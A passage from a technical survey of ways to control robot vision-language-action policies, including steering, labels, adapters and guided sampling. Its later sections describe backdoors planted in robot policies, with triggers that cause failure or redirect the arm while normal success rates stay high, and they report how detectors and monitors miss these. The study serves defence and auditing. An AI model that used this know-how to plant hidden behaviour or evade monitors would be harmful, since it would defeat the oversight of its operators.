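The activation differences of Minder and colleagues would also need adapting. Because the penguin data are narrow, subtracting the original model's activations would probably leave a strong trace, but it would mostly reflect what all 75 recordings share, such as the toy, the basket and the camera view. Carry height varies across the recordings, so averaging over low, medium and high carries would cancel much of its effect. It would be better to compare the policy trained on all three heights with the one trained without low carries, because the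 shared parts of the task would largely cancel out. Differences due to chance in training would remain, which is another reason to train several policies of each kind.

The language models were also trained to hide their behaviour, whereas nothing in the penguin data discourages a low carry. A method that works by getting around a refusal may therefore not work on a robot. Recovery also has to be more reliable in a robot, because an operator needs the arm to carry the toy low and reach the basket nearly every time, while an auditor needs only one revealing answer among many useless ones.

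Prefilling has a close robot equivalent that requires no steering. An operator could start a rollout with the penguin already in the gripper at 10 cm and the arm moving sideways, as in the middle of a low recording. A policy that has learned the low carry should continue towards the basket. A policy trained only on medium carries should lift the toy further or behave erratically, because in its training data the arm is at 10 cm only on its way up or down. If the policy trained on all three heights also fails to continue, it may not have learned a low carry that steering could recover.

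## Labels, learned updates and guided sampling as means of control

Activation steering is one of several ways to make a robot carry a toy lower. An operator could also describe the height in the training instructions, train a small correction to the weights, or push each action towards a goal while the policy generates it. Someone who just wants a low carry may not care whether it comes from the 25 low penguin recordings. They care about controllability, which has five parts here:

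- Range: the span of heights the operator can reach while the robot still completes the task.
- Precision: how close the carries come to the requested height, including their scatter from one rollout to the next.
- Effect on other behaviour: any change the operator didn't ask for, such as a different grasp or more failures on other tasks.
- Task success retained: the success rate on the controlled task, compared with the rate without control.
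- Data needed: the demonstrations, labels, measurements and rollouts required beyond those that trained the policy.

A method can have a wide range and still be imprecise. Suppose it can set the average carrying height anywhere from 10 to 30 cm, but the height varies between carries at any one setting, with a standard deviation of 4 cm. If the operator uses settings of 10, 20 and 30 cm, about one in five carries requested at 20 cm will be closer to one of the other two heights. With only the 10 and 30 cm settings, fewer than one carry in 100 would be closer to the wrong height.

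### Describing how as well as what

No word in the penguin instructions goes with any particular height, and labelling fixes this directly. For *FineVLA*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 972,247 robot recordings from ten open datasets, grouped similar recordings of each task, and kept 47,159 representative ones. A VLM described each one step by step, and people corrected the descriptions against the video. The average instruction grew from 9 words to 97. The descriptions cover ten topics, including which arm moves, how the gripper approaches and touches the object, and what path it follows.

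This selection can remove variation before anyone labels it. Hu and colleagues note that many near-duplicate recordings differ only in speed or small shifts in position. They compared recordings using dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one recording in time to match another, so slow and fast versions of the same path look almost identical. Slow and fast recordings of the toy seal would probably end up in one group, and most would never receive a description.

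Hu and colleagues trained policies on seven mixtures of plain and detailed instructions. In the 1:1 mixture, half of the training steps used a detailed instruction. Before testing on a real two-armed robot, they fine-tuned each policy on 600 further demonstrations of 12 tabletop tasks. They tested, in nearly the same scene, pairs of instructions that differed in one respect, such as whether to approach from above or from the side, with ten trials per variant. The scores below are averages out of 100 with partial credit for completed steps, so they are not success rates.

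| Aspect named in the instruction | Plain only | 1:1 mixture | Detailed only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object pose (standing or lying) | 24 | 47 | 41 |
| Object colour | 22 | 40 | 25 |
| Approach direction | 60 | 78 | 70 |
| Rotation direction | 76 | 86 | 80 |
| Choice of arm | 60 | 64 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to what the plain instructions left out. These gave no guidance on pose, colour or approach direction, but the task sometimes implied which arm to use or which way to turn. In the earlier notation for styles, a detailed description D adds I(Z; D | L, O) bits about the style Z. This cannot exceed H(Z | L, O), the uncertainty left once the policy has the plain instruction L and the observation O. If demonstrators approach from above half the time and from the side half the time, regardless of the scene, one bit remains. If they use the nearer arm 95% of the time,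 only 0.29 bits remain. The policy then gains little in training by using the word for the arm, and it has few examples of the farther arm to learn from.

A high starting score also leaves less room for improvement. Rotation started at 76 and gained 10 of a possible 24 points, a larger share than pose, which gained 23 of a possible 76. But starting scores don't explain the small gain for arms, because arms and approach direction both started at 60, and arms gained only 4 points while approach direction gained 18.

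A policy could score 60 without responding to the instruction. If it always used its right arm, it would be correct in half of the trials and might earn partial credit in the rest. The scores for choice of arm, with or without detailed instructions, could therefore come from a policy that mostly ignores which arm the instruction names.

The individual gains are also uncertain. If scores in single trials have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between two 20-trial averages has a standard error of 11 points. A gain of 4 points could then easily be chance, and even a gain of 18 would not be conclusive by itself. The stronger evidence is that all five aspects improved both with the 1:1 mixture and with one that had half as many detailed instructions as plain ones.

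Some of the improvement may come from the choice of recordings rather than the wording of the instructions. The paper describes the mixing in two ways. In one passage, the plain set contains all 86,662 recordings in the largest collection, while the detailed set contains only the 5,872 selected ones. A higher share of detailed instructions would then also mean more training on recordings chosen for quality and variety. In another, the mixing happens only in later fine-tuning. Training on the selected recordings with their plain instructions, sampled just as often, would separate the two effects.

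Policies trained only on detailed instructions did worse on every aspect than those trained on the 1:1 mixture. Hu and colleagues suggest that they had too little experience with short commands. In simulation, the mixture also improved performance on ordinary tasks. With the largest collection, the success rate on the easier version of the benchmark was 71.8% with plain instructions, 86.8% with the mixture and 78.3% with only detailed instructions.

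The penguin data would be much easier to label, because a short program could calculate each recording's carry height from the joint positions and add it to the instruction. The operator could leave the instruction unchanged for some recordings at every height, so that the policy would still work when no height is requested.

### How labels change the default

Labels can also change what a policy does when the instruction doesn't specify a style. Suppose someone adds "low" to the instructions of 20 of the 25 low recordings and leaves the other 55 alone. Among the recordings with the plain instruction, the share of low carries falls from 25 in 75 (33%) to 5 in 55 (9%). The policy still trains on every low carry, but it should seldom carry low unless the instruction includes "low".

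Inoculation prompting uses this idea in language models. Trainers name an unwanted trait in the training prompts so that the model shows less of it when a later prompt doesn't mention it. For the penguin policy, a few dozen rollouts with the plain instruction would show whether labelling had the same effect. It might not if the policy makes little use of its instruction, as in lock-in, because the policy could then keep mixing all three heights whatever the instruction contained.

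With a speed tag, the policy receives the word "slow" again for every action chunk, so it is also less likely than the unlabelled seal policy to change speed partway.

Researchers can also edit demonstrations to create the variation that the tags describe. According to Tcheng and Zhu, *TempoVLA* (2026) trains speed control into π0.5 with retimed demonstrations. Merging neighbouring actions speeds up a demonstration, and splitting them slows it down. This requires no new recordings and can add speeds that no demonstrator used, but Tcheng and Zhu point out that it does not extend easily to other styles. For example, merging two steps of a high carry makes the carry faster without lowering it.

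Tags could also mark quality. If someone rated each recording as smooth or clumsy, the policy could learn from all of them, and the operator could ask for smooth movements. All tags require someone to notice the difference and record it before training. Activation steering can in principle start after training, without retraining the policy.

### Searching for a wording that works

An operator with an existing policy can also search for better instructions, whereas Häon and colleagues tried only one wording for each style. In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) automated such a search while keeping the policy's weights fixed. A small VLM takes the current camera image and generates the instruction for the next few actions. To train it, they took sequences of instructions that described the task, used a language model to rewrite each sequence 16 times, and ran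 the policy with the rewritten sequences. They then trained the VLM on the sequences that improved task success most. On a real cube-sorting task, this raised the success rate of MolmoAct2, a VLA, from 40% to 77% over 30 trials.

The same search could use carry height as its reward instead of success. It would probably help with behaviours like holding a mug by its handle, because better wording had already made that grasp more common. For the penguin policy, the search could find only connections between words and height that existed before fine-tuning or arose by accident. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may not respond to language at all.

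Steering can make the robot worse, so they also use a separate predictor that estimates from the first camera image how much the new instructions will improve success. The system keeps the original instruction if the estimate is too low. To set the cut-off, they collected situations in which steering had done harm and chose a value that only 10% of the estimates for them exceeded. In simulation, this reduced the share of harmful situations in which the system still steered from 38.9% to 9.3%. Overall success was 70.9% with steering always on, 75.0% with an uncalibrated cut-off of zero and 76.0% with the calibrated one.

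The 10% limit holds only when new situations resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. It also limits the share of harmful situations that receive steering, not the share of steered rollouts that go wrong. An operator could apply the same check to activation steering and leave the activations unchanged where the predictor indicates failure. The check requires extra rollouts to find where steering does harm.

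### Recordings that overlap

Labels may not be enough to change a movement that is already under way, since the VLAs that Chen and colleagues tested often carried on with the old task after its instruction changed. Their steerability score is the average success rate after switching to each of the other tasks at several moments, with ten rollouts per switch. For two tasks, they also define a coverage ratio,

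SCR = (states from which the policy can do either task on request) / (states from which it can do at least one).

If a policy can do at least one of the tasks from 80 states, but can do whichever task is requested from only 20 of them, its ratio is 0.25. A policy can have a low ratio even if it does each task well from that task's usual starting positions.

Chen and colleagues attribute low scores to how people collect data. Operators record each task separately, with one instruction throughout, so the recordings rarely contain the same state with different instructions and actions.

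To add the missing contrast, the method takes states from one task, connects each to a similar stage of another task, and trains on the result with the other task's instruction. In simulation, the full method raised success after a switch by about 10 percentage points. In a real kitchen scene, the paper's text reports success rates of 33% with ordinary fine-tuning and 73% with the method, but the five switches listed in its table average 40% and 84%. Before any fine-tuning, π0.5 always succeeded in switching from closing the oven to putting a bowl on a shelf. After fine-tuning on the separate tasks, it never did. With the added transitions, it succeeded in 80% of trials.

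These experiments involve changing tasks, but the same problem would affect carry height. In the invented example with carries at 10, 20 and 30 cm, labelled recordings would show the policy what to do for "low" and for "high" as the hand rises through 10 cm. But no recording shows an arm at 25 cm coming down to continue at 10 cm. A labelled policy might therefore let an operator choose the height before the lift but not correct it halfway to the basket. Adding some recordings in which the height changes partway, with the new height in the instruction, would provide the missing examples.

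### Small updates trained on a reward

Tcheng and Zhu change the weights but train very few numbers. Their adapters give each weight matrix W in the feed-forward layers an update

ΔW = U Σ R Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V come from W itself and keep only its two strongest directions. R is a 2 × 2 matrix, built by adding fixed random matrices in learned proportions. Training adjusts only these proportions. With eight of them in each of the 32 layers, the adapter has 256 trainable parameters. Other versions had between 8 and 384.

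The goal is to carry the object as high as possible without failing too often:

maximise E[style | success], subject to P(success) ≥ 0.9.

Here, style is a score for carry height relative to the unsteered policy. It is averaged only over successful rollouts, so a rollout that lifts a bowl high and then drops it does not count toward the score.

They trained on two tasks, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate, and compared two ways of finding the update. An evolution strategy tries 24 slightly different updates at a time and moves towards the ones that score best. A policy-gradient method (GRPO) compares groups of rollouts from the same starting position and makes the actions in the better rollouts more likely. The evolution strategy produced the largest change. With 256 parameters, it raised the carry by 120 mm on the cabinet task and 135 mm on the plate task, with 92% success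 on the two tasks combined.

On the eight tasks that Tcheng and Zhu left out of training, average success fell from 96% to 24% with this update, and to 54% with the policy-gradient update of the same size. To reduce the damage, Tcheng and Zhu multiplied the finished update by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.6, the policy-gradient update still raised the carry by 32 mm, about half its full effect, and success on the eight tasks recovered to 93%.

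The update that lifted the bowl highest was not the most useful after scaling. The heights in the table are averages over the two trained tasks, and the last column shows the results after each update was scaled down until the other eight tasks succeeded 90% of the time.

| Update | Carry raised at full strength | Success on other tasks | Carry raised with 90% success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
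| Evolution strategy, 256 parameters | 127 mm | 24% | About 10 mm |
| Policy gradient, 128 parameters | 39 mm | 76% | About 26 mm |
| Policy gradient, 256 parameters | 65 mm | 54% | About 36 mm |

An operator who uses the update only for bowl tasks might not mind the loss elsewhere, since setting α to zero restores the original policy, but someone would have to know when to turn the update on. The change also transferred to some tasks without training on them. When the robot put the bowl on the stove, the policy-gradient update raised the carry by about 55 mm, with 98% success. The change transferred only weakly to moving a wine bottle and to tasks with several steps.

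The 127 mm may not be the limit of what such an update can do. Training gave no extra credit for a style score above 5 in any rollout, and the evolution strategy reached an average of 5.78. The comparisons between methods are less certain because each version comes from a single training run and the evolution strategy had several times as many rollouts to learn from.

This approach needs a reward and many rollouts, but no demonstrations of the style. The 256-parameter policy-gradient update took 200 rounds of 64 rollouts, or 12,800 in total. At one minute per rollout, a real arm would need almost nine days running continuously. In simulation, an average policy-gradient run took under eight hours on two GPUs.

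These updates appear to have created a new movement, so they reveal little about latent behaviour. A stricter reward, such as one that favours paths close to the 25 low recordings, could bring the method closer to recovery. A policy trained without those recordings could then serve as a control.

### Training the activation edits themselves

Reinforcement learning can also train the activation edits and leave every weight in the policy alone. Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, did this for a navigation policy that flies small drones. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the policy's activations and chose features whose activity correlated consistently with the behaviour they wanted to control. At every moment, a small trained network then changes the strength ℓ of each chosen feature to

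ℓ′ = mℓ + c.

Setting c = 0 gives the scaling that Jin and colleagues used, but a nonzero c can also turn on an inactive feature. The network computes m and c from the drone's current state and the positions of nearby drones.

Das and colleagues used this to make the drones follow set speeds, fly in a square formation and avoid surveillance cameras. The original policy had no information about cameras and had never trained with them. The small network receives the camera positions and turns them into edits, so avoiding cameras is a new behaviour built on the old policy's flying skills. Speed is closer to a style the policy might already vary, but a reward for matching a given speed could produce new speeds too.

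### Guiding the action while it forms

Each step in which a diffusion or flow-matching policy turns noise into an action is a chance to push the result somewhere else. In DynaGuide, Du and Song do this with a separate dynamics model, which predicts what the camera will show at the end of the task if the robot takes a given action. The operator supplies images of wanted and unwanted outcomes. An image encoder turns these into vectors z⁺ and z⁻, and the model's prediction ẑ gets the score

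d = log Σ exp(−‖ẑ − z⁺‖²/σ) − log Σ exp(−‖ẑ − z⁻‖²/σ),

where each sum runs over the images of that kind. The score rises when the prediction is close to at least one wanted image and falls when it is close to an unwanted one. At each step, the policy estimates the noise ε in the action, and DynaGuide changes this estimate to

ε̂ = ε − s√(1 − ᾱ) ∇ₐd.

The gradient ∇ₐd is the change in the action that would raise the score fastest. The operator sets s, the strength of the push, and ᾱ comes from the policy's noise schedule. If s is too large, the movement can become jerky or incoherent. Du and Song therefore repeat each step several times so that the policy's own estimate brings the action back towards plausible movements.

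In a simulated scene with drawers, switches and other fixed parts, the robot did what the operator wanted in 70% of rollouts on average, almost nine times as often as without guidance. When Du and Song gave it several wanted outcomes, it spread its rollouts over them and succeeded 80% of the time on average. It also avoided unwanted outcomes almost completely. With guidance, a real robot that normally chose between two cups at random chose the requested colour in 72.5% of trials.

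Guidance can bring out behaviour that the policy rarely shows. Du and Song retrained the policy with only 1% of the original recordings of turning on a switch, and with guidance it still turned on the switch in 40% of rollouts. Drawing several actions and keeping the best one worked less well, because the policy seldom proposed the right movement. However, they reduced the recordings only in the policy's training data, so the dynamics model could still supply information about the switch. Guidance also doubled how often a policy trained only on cups touched a computer mouse, but this is new behaviour rather than recovery.

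The main obstacle to controlling carrying style is that the operator specifies an outcome. Low, medium and high carries all end with the penguin in the basket, so they have almost the same score d and the gradient hardly steers the robot towards any one of them. Du and Song acknowledge that an operator can't easily use their method to specify how the robot should reach a goal. A model that predicted only a second or so ahead might help, because images from the middle of low and high carries look different. The operator might not need a dynamics model to control height, because the hand's height can be calculated geometrically from the joint positions and its gradient could guide the action directly.

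Du and Song's method also requires a policy that removes noise in steps. It would suit π0's action expert but not the token-based π0-FAST in the penguin experiment.

Yan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Steertuning Policies from a Few Human Videos*, guide the action with a demonstration instead of an image. They add noise to the demonstrated action a* until it is as noisy as the policy's unfinished action x, then blend the two:

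x ← w a* + (1 − w) x.

With w = 1, the robot replays the demonstration. The experiments used w = 0.3 and combined blending with two minutes of LoRA fine-tuning on five human demonstrations of the new task. The table gives results for three tasks with ten trials each.

| Method | Successes |
|---|---|
| Guidance only | 7 of 30 |
| Two minutes of fine-tuning only | 0 of 30 |
| Both | 25 of 30 |
| A full day of fine-tuning only | 23 of 30 |

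Yan and colleagues say that guidance can push a policy towards a demonstration but can't teach it something it doesn't know. Their policy had never trained on these tasks, so the 23% result for guidance alone is weak evidence of how well guidance would select a style that a policy had already learned. A test of that could use one of the 25 low penguin recordings as a*. If the policy had learned the low carry, a mild push towards it might be enough, and the policy could adapt the rest of the movement to the toy's current position.

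The choice of demonstration would matter. Yan and colleagues chose the one whose objects were arranged most like those in the current scene. When they chose by the wrist's starting position instead, success fell from 83% to 57%. For the penguin, the best demonstration would have the toy in about the same place as in the current scene. Otherwise, the guidance might pull the hand towards a spot where there is nothing to grasp.

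### Comparing the methods

These experiments used different robots, tasks and scores, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. There is the least evidence about precision. To measure it, researchers could request carries of 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 cm, run ten rollouts at each setting, and report the average error and the spread. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, each average would have a standard error of about 1.3 cm, small enough to show whether the carry changes with the request.

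In the table, a dash means the experiment produced no figure or clear finding for that measure. "Other behaviour" includes performance on tasks the operator was not trying to change.

| Method | Range | Precision | Other behaviour | Task success | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value vectors on the UR5 (Häon and colleagues) | Lower carries, without averages | — | — | — | None |
| Observer steering (Buurmeijer and colleagues) | Lifts below 10 cm or above 20 cm | Usually met the limit | — | Stayed high | Measured rollouts |
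| Detailed instructions, 1:1 (Hu and colleagues) | Two options for each of five aspects | Scores of 40 to 86, which also reflect task success | Two general tasks rose from 72 to 84 and from 35 to 40 | 72% to 87% in simulation | Detailed descriptions of selected recordings |
| Policy-gradient update, 256 parameters (Tcheng and Zhu) | 65 mm higher | — | Other tasks fell from 96% to 54% | 99% to 93% | 12,800 simulated rollouts |
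| The same update at α = 0.6 | 32 mm higher | — | Other tasks at 93% | — | Rollouts to choose α |
| DynaGuide (Du and Song) | Choice of outcome, not style | — | — | 70% for the wanted outcome | Interaction data and outcome images |
| Guidance plus brief fine-tuning (Yan and colleagues) | New tasks, not styles | — | — | 83% | Five demonstrations per task |

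## Behaviour that instructions do not reveal

Every method of control covered so far starts from a behaviour that someone has named, such as a low carry. A fine-tuned policy may also have learned behaviours that nobody thought to ask about, and some of them could be dangerous. A natural way to look for them is to try many instructions and watch what the robot does. In terms of the policy π(a | o, l), this test varies the instruction l while the scene, and so the observation o, stays much the same. The test finds a behaviour only if one of the instructions makes it common in that scene.

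### Hurried operators, accidental cues and planted cues

Suppose that in 10 of 200 hypothetical recordings, the operator was in a hurry and dropped the toy into the basket instead of lowering it in. No instruction mentions the hurry, so rewording the instruction may not make drops more common. If the policy drops the toy as often as the operator did, 5% of its rollouts end with a drop. An inspector who tries 20 instructions once each then has a 36% chance of never seeing one (0.95²⁰). Drops are also easy to overlook because the toy still lands in the basket and the rollout counts as a success, but the same habit could do damage if the robot were carrying a glass.

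A behaviour can also depend on the scene by accident. Suppose the hurried operator worked only in the late afternoon, when the sun shone on the table, and the policy learned to drop the toy whenever the table is sunlit. An inspector who works in the morning will see no drops under any instruction. The scene can also outweigh the instruction. When Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction, it sometimes put the bowl on the stove. Changing the instruction exposed that behaviour only because the bowl and the stove were in view.

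An inspector has to change the scene as well as the instruction to find such links. If ten features of the scene can each take two values, such as sun or shade, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible scenes, and testing each one ten times takes 10,240 rollouts. Changing one feature at a time takes only 11 scenes and 110 rollouts, but it misses any behaviour that requires two changes at once.

Someone can also plant a behaviour by tampering with the training data or the model so that the behaviour appears only when a chosen cue is present. Security researchers call this a backdoor and the cue a trigger. Instruction tests miss it if the cue is absent from the test scene, and the person who planted it can choose a cue that an inspector is unlikely to include. *TMT* (2026), a study of detecting planted behaviour in VLAs, includes a backdoor that requires a word in the instruction and a cue in the camera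 image together, so varying only the words or only the scene would not find it.

### Normal success rates and planted behaviour

*BadVLA* (2025), published at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS, showed that planted behaviour can make a VLA fail at its task when the cue appears. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, reproduced this behaviour in OpenVLA, with 500 rollouts per LIBERO suite. The policies succeeded in 94.0% to 98.6% of rollouts without the cue and in none with it, so a user could not have detected the planted behaviour from the normal success rates.

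The concealment was less complete in π0.5, where Fu and colleagues also tested policies without the planted behaviour:

| Task | Ordinary policy | Planted behaviour, no cue | Planted behaviour, cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 95.8% | 91.2% | 0.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.4% | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| LIBERO Goal | 92.8% | 93.2% | 0.6% |
| LIBERO 10 | 88.4% | 79.8% | 0.0% |
| Real arm, strawberries into a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
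| Real arm, placing and stacking blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

On the strawberry task, success without the cue was 30 percentage points lower than for the ordinary policy, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But a user can notice it only by comparing the two policies. Someone who had downloaded only one would see 17 successes in 30 attempts and might conclude that strawberries are hard to pick up.

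Users can't assume that fine-tuning a downloaded policy on clean data will make it safe, because this doesn't reliably remove planted behaviour. *BadVLA* reports that its planted behaviour remained highly effective after fine-tuning on new tasks, with an attack success rate of 98.2% in one case. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) found that the same method averaged only 31.7% on LIBERO after fine-tuning, compared with 95.3% for its own method. The two papers may have used different fine-tuning procedures, and the 98.2% is one favourable case rather than an average.

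### Defences

Fu and colleagues tried heavily compressing the camera image and adding noise to it, but both papers' types of policy still failed every time the cue appeared. Resetting some of the weights hardly affected the *BadVLA* type. It worked better on the other type, but the cue still cut the normal success rate by 21% to 99%, depending on the suite. Pruning parts of the network ruined normal performance.

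Their own defence monitors the policy's activations while it runs. It projects each position's activations onto the vocabulary, much as researchers do with value vectors, and calculates an uncertainty

u = V / (2V + Σ exp(s_w)),

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and s_w is the score for token w. In a normal scene, u varies across the image. With the cue present, it became nearly uniform. The defence combines this with other statistics and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set on normal rollouts. It then masks small regions of the image one at a time, looks for a region whose removal returns the total to normal, and paints over it before the policy acts.

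With the cue present, the method raised success from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6% in the OpenVLA tests, with no false alarms in 4,000 normal rollouts. Recovery was less complete on the real arm, at 15 of 30 for strawberries and 24 of 30 for blocks. The method assumes that the cue occupies a small part of the image, so it offers no guarantee against a cue that changes the whole view or appears in the instruction.

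A monitor must also avoid flagging every unfamiliar task as an attack. *TMT* compared eleven detectors, fitted on normal rollouts of three LIBERO tasks and tested on other tasks in the same suite. Some were designed to detect planted behaviour, while others, such as ReDiffuser and FIPER, came from methods for estimating a policy's confidence or predicting failure. Each cell below gives the share of affected rollouts the detector caught, then its false alarms on normal rollouts.

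| Detector | Task failure | Redirected to another goal | Gripper opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TMT* | 100%, 0.6% | 83%, 8.6% | 74%, 0% |
| Fu and colleagues | 100%, 0.6% | 18%, 51% | 0.4%, 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100%, 4.0% | 15%, 0.3% | 23%, 0% |
| FIPER | 0%, 1.7% | 5%, 1.1% | 26%, 0% |

Redirection is harder to detect than failure, probably because the redirected robot carries out a task that looks sensible but is the wrong one. Unfamiliar tasks also make detection harder. Several detectors caught most of the redirected rollouts when they could train on normal rollouts of every task.

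The *TMT* detector trains one network to recognise normal input to the backbone and another to predict how each layer normally changes its activations. For activations H_ℓ entering layer ℓ, the second network predicts

Δ_ℓ = (H_{ℓ+1} − H_ℓ) / σ_ℓ,

where σ_ℓ adjusts for the usual size of the change. Large prediction errors raise an alarm. On unfamiliar tasks, this network did most of the work. The input network alone caught only 15% of the rollouts in which the gripper opened.

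The detector selects the layer to monitor using an earlier rollout in which the planted behaviour appeared. A user without such a rollout would have to rely on the weaker network, so the 74% may overstate how well the detector would catch a first incident on an unfamiliar task. The paper also describes its comparisons as post hoc, which makes an independent test more important.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem if planted behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 rollouts contain the cue for a redirected goal. At the rates in the table, the *TMT* detector would catch about 8 of them and raise about 860 false alarms on the others. An operator who had to investigate every alarm might start ignoring them. The detector did better in a small test on a real arm, where it caught every redirected rollout on two unfamiliar tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler detector did equally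 well, so the test was too easy to show which was better.

*TMT* also tried to remove the behaviour through further training. A frozen copy of the policy chose actions from normal images, and the researchers trained a second copy to choose the same actions with and without the cue. The success rate with the cue present rose from almost zero to between 92% and 96%, while the rate without it changed by at most 2.2 percentage points. The training requires pairs of images with and without the cue, so it can repair a policy only after someone has found the cue.

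### Screening recordings before fine-tuning

A team that makes its own recordings can look for unwanted behaviour before training on them. In language models, work on persona vectors (2025) does this using activations. A persona vector v is the difference between a model's average activations when its answers show some trait, such as flattery, and when they don't. For a training prompt x with answer y, researchers calculate

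Δ = [h(x, y) − h(x, ŷ)] · v / ‖v‖,

where h is the average activation over an answer and ŷ is the answer the model gave before fine-tuning. If Δ is large on average, training on the data is likely to strengthen the trait. Researchers can also use Δ to select individual examples for removal.

The closest robot counterpart is the featurizer study, which used internal activity to find moments in DROID when a gripper reopened after a missed grasp. One could follow the persona-vector method more closely by setting y to a recorded action chunk and ŷ to the chunk the policy would have produced from the same images. This comparison would mean little for the penguin data, because π0-FAST could not do the task before fine-tuning. A better baseline might be the other recordings at the same stage of the task.

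A short program that reads the joint positions could flag the hurried recordings more simply, because in them the gripper opens too high above the basket. It could also check whether the flagged recordings have something else in common. Suppose 40 of the 200 recordings were made in sunlight, including all 10 hurried ones. If hurry and sunlight were unrelated, the chance that all 10 would be in sunlight would be less than one in ten million. The team could then record more careful placements in sunlight or remove the hurried recordings.

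This kind of screening works well for accidental links, because the cue and the behaviour must both appear in the recordings. But checking 100 features of the scene at the 5% significance level would produce about five false leads. The team would need rollouts to confirm any link, and would still miss differences that nobody measured. Screening also can't find behaviour planted before the team received the policy, because the team's own recordings may contain no trace of the cue or the behaviour.

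### Steering as an inspection tool

Activation steering might help an inspector find behaviour that neither instructions nor ordinary scenes bring out. Häon and colleagues suggest that it could become a tool for inspecting and auditing policies. The inspector would amplify one activation direction after another and look for unexpected movements. It is easy to misinterpret both finding such a movement and finding none.

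In Jin and colleagues' test with coloured chips, naming a colour in the instruction affected where the arm went, but amplifying six "red" value vectors had much the same effect as amplifying random ones. An inspector who had only the value vectors to work with could wrongly take this null result to mean that the policy had not learned to distinguish red from yellow. For a planted or unlabelled behaviour, there may be no instruction that could correct the mistake.

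How reassuring a null result is depends on how often the method finds behaviours that are really there. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a policy contains some hidden behaviour. Suppose also that steering would reveal it 40% of the time, and would produce a false finding in 5% of policies without it. After a null result, the probability is

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.21.

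A steering campaign that found nothing would have lowered the inspector's estimate only from 30% to 21%. If the method revealed the behaviour 95% of the time, the same result would have lowered the estimate to about 2%.

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for steering in robots. Researchers could measure them on VLAs with planted behaviour, much as they do on the audited language models, because they know what those policies will do. So far, Fu and colleagues and *TMT* have used such VLAs to test monitors and repairs, not steering.

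A positive result can also mislead, because a behaviour produced by steering may never occur in normal use. Jin and colleagues amplified features that made π0.5 lift a bowl several centimetres higher without failing its task. An inspector who found this effect by accident might report that the policy sometimes lifts bowls too high, but the result shows only that it can do so when someone changes its activations.

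To find out, the inspector could record the feature's activity in unsteered rollouts across many scenes. If the activity never reaches the steered level at the same stage of the task, the high lift probably depends on the intervention. If it does in a few scenes, the inspector can run the unsteered policy there and measure the lift directly. Even then, amplifying one feature leaves the others as they were, and that combination may not occur naturally. The inspector can therefore use steering to suggest which behaviour to look for, but needs unsteered rollouts to establish how often it happens.

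### Hazards of steering a physical arm

An inspector who tries many directions on a real robot will sometimes make it move unpredictably. Jin and colleagues found that a small change in steering strength can take π0.5 from being almost unaffected to collapsing. Halving the activity of one feature in the action expert lowered the average bowl lift by about 0.5 cm, and the policy still succeeded in 29 of 30 rollouts. Cutting it to zero lowered the lift by 14 cm, and every rollout failed. In another layer, reducing single features to 70% of their activity cut success from about 96% to 71%.

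A strength that is safe for one feature may be unsafe for another. An operator also cannot safely find the limit by raising the strength until something goes wrong, because the first sign of trouble may be a collision. Jin and colleagues restricted the range of feature strengths in all their hardware trials because aggressive edits could cause large movements and endanger the robot and people nearby. They leave it to future work to determine which strengths are safe.

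A steered policy can fail by moving too much or by hardly moving. In one simulated rollout with a feature removed, π0.5's arm became unstable and kept moving until the 220-step limit, whereas the normal policy finished in 97 steps. OpenVLA often stalled when the researchers replaced its activations with an imperfect reconstruction. It output near-zero actions, so the camera image barely changed and the policy kept outputting near-zero actions.

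Task success alone does not show that a steered movement is safe. When Jin and colleagues removed selected features from OpenVLA, the robot's hand moved an average of 4.5 cm away from its normal path, even in rollouts where both the normal and edited policies succeeded. Removing random features moved it 1.8 cm. A 4.5 cm deviation may not matter over an empty table, but it could if a person's hand or a shelf were close to the normal path.

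Action chunks delay the policy's response to new camera images. On the real arm, π0.5 supplied 50 actions at a time and the robot executed 30 per second, so once a bad chunk had started, the policy could not respond for up to 1.7 seconds. An operator therefore needs a stop button or a separate safety system that doesn't wait for the next chunk.

### Computing steered actions without executing them

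In their speed test, Häon and colleagues avoided most of these hazards by computing the steered actions but sending only the unsteered ones to the arm. If steering had produced a sudden lunge, the log would have recorded it, but the arm would not have carried it out. An inspector can use the same approach to compare hundreds of steering directions on the same images, including some from old recordings, and reject any direction whose actions exceed a limit on speed or height.

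The weakness is that the steered policy never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. Let x_t be how far steering has moved the hand from its normal path after t steps. Suppose each steered action adds 2 mm and the policy corrects a fraction k of any existing deviation, so that

x_{t+1} = (1 − k)x_t + 2 mm.

The logged actions show a 2 mm difference at every step, whatever the value of k. After 50 executed steps, the results would be very different:

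| How the policy responds to a deviation | Deviation after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Corrects 10% of it at each step (k = 0.1) | 2 cm |
| Ignores it (k = 0) | 10 cm |
| Increases it by 5% at each step (k = −0.05) | 42 cm |

The value of k can't be read from the log because the arm never leaves its normal path. The log also can't show whether a steered grasp would hold or whether the toy would reach the basket. Passing this test therefore justifies trying a direction in simulation, where a collision does no damage, but not running it at full speed on hardware.

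In the first trials on a real arm, a controller outside the policy should limit speed, force and position, so that the limits hold however steering affects the network. The controller could, for example, clip the commanded motion, as in the simulated lifting tests. Such limits can keep the arm away from people and stop it from striking the table, but they would not prevent it from opening its gripper and dropping what it holds.
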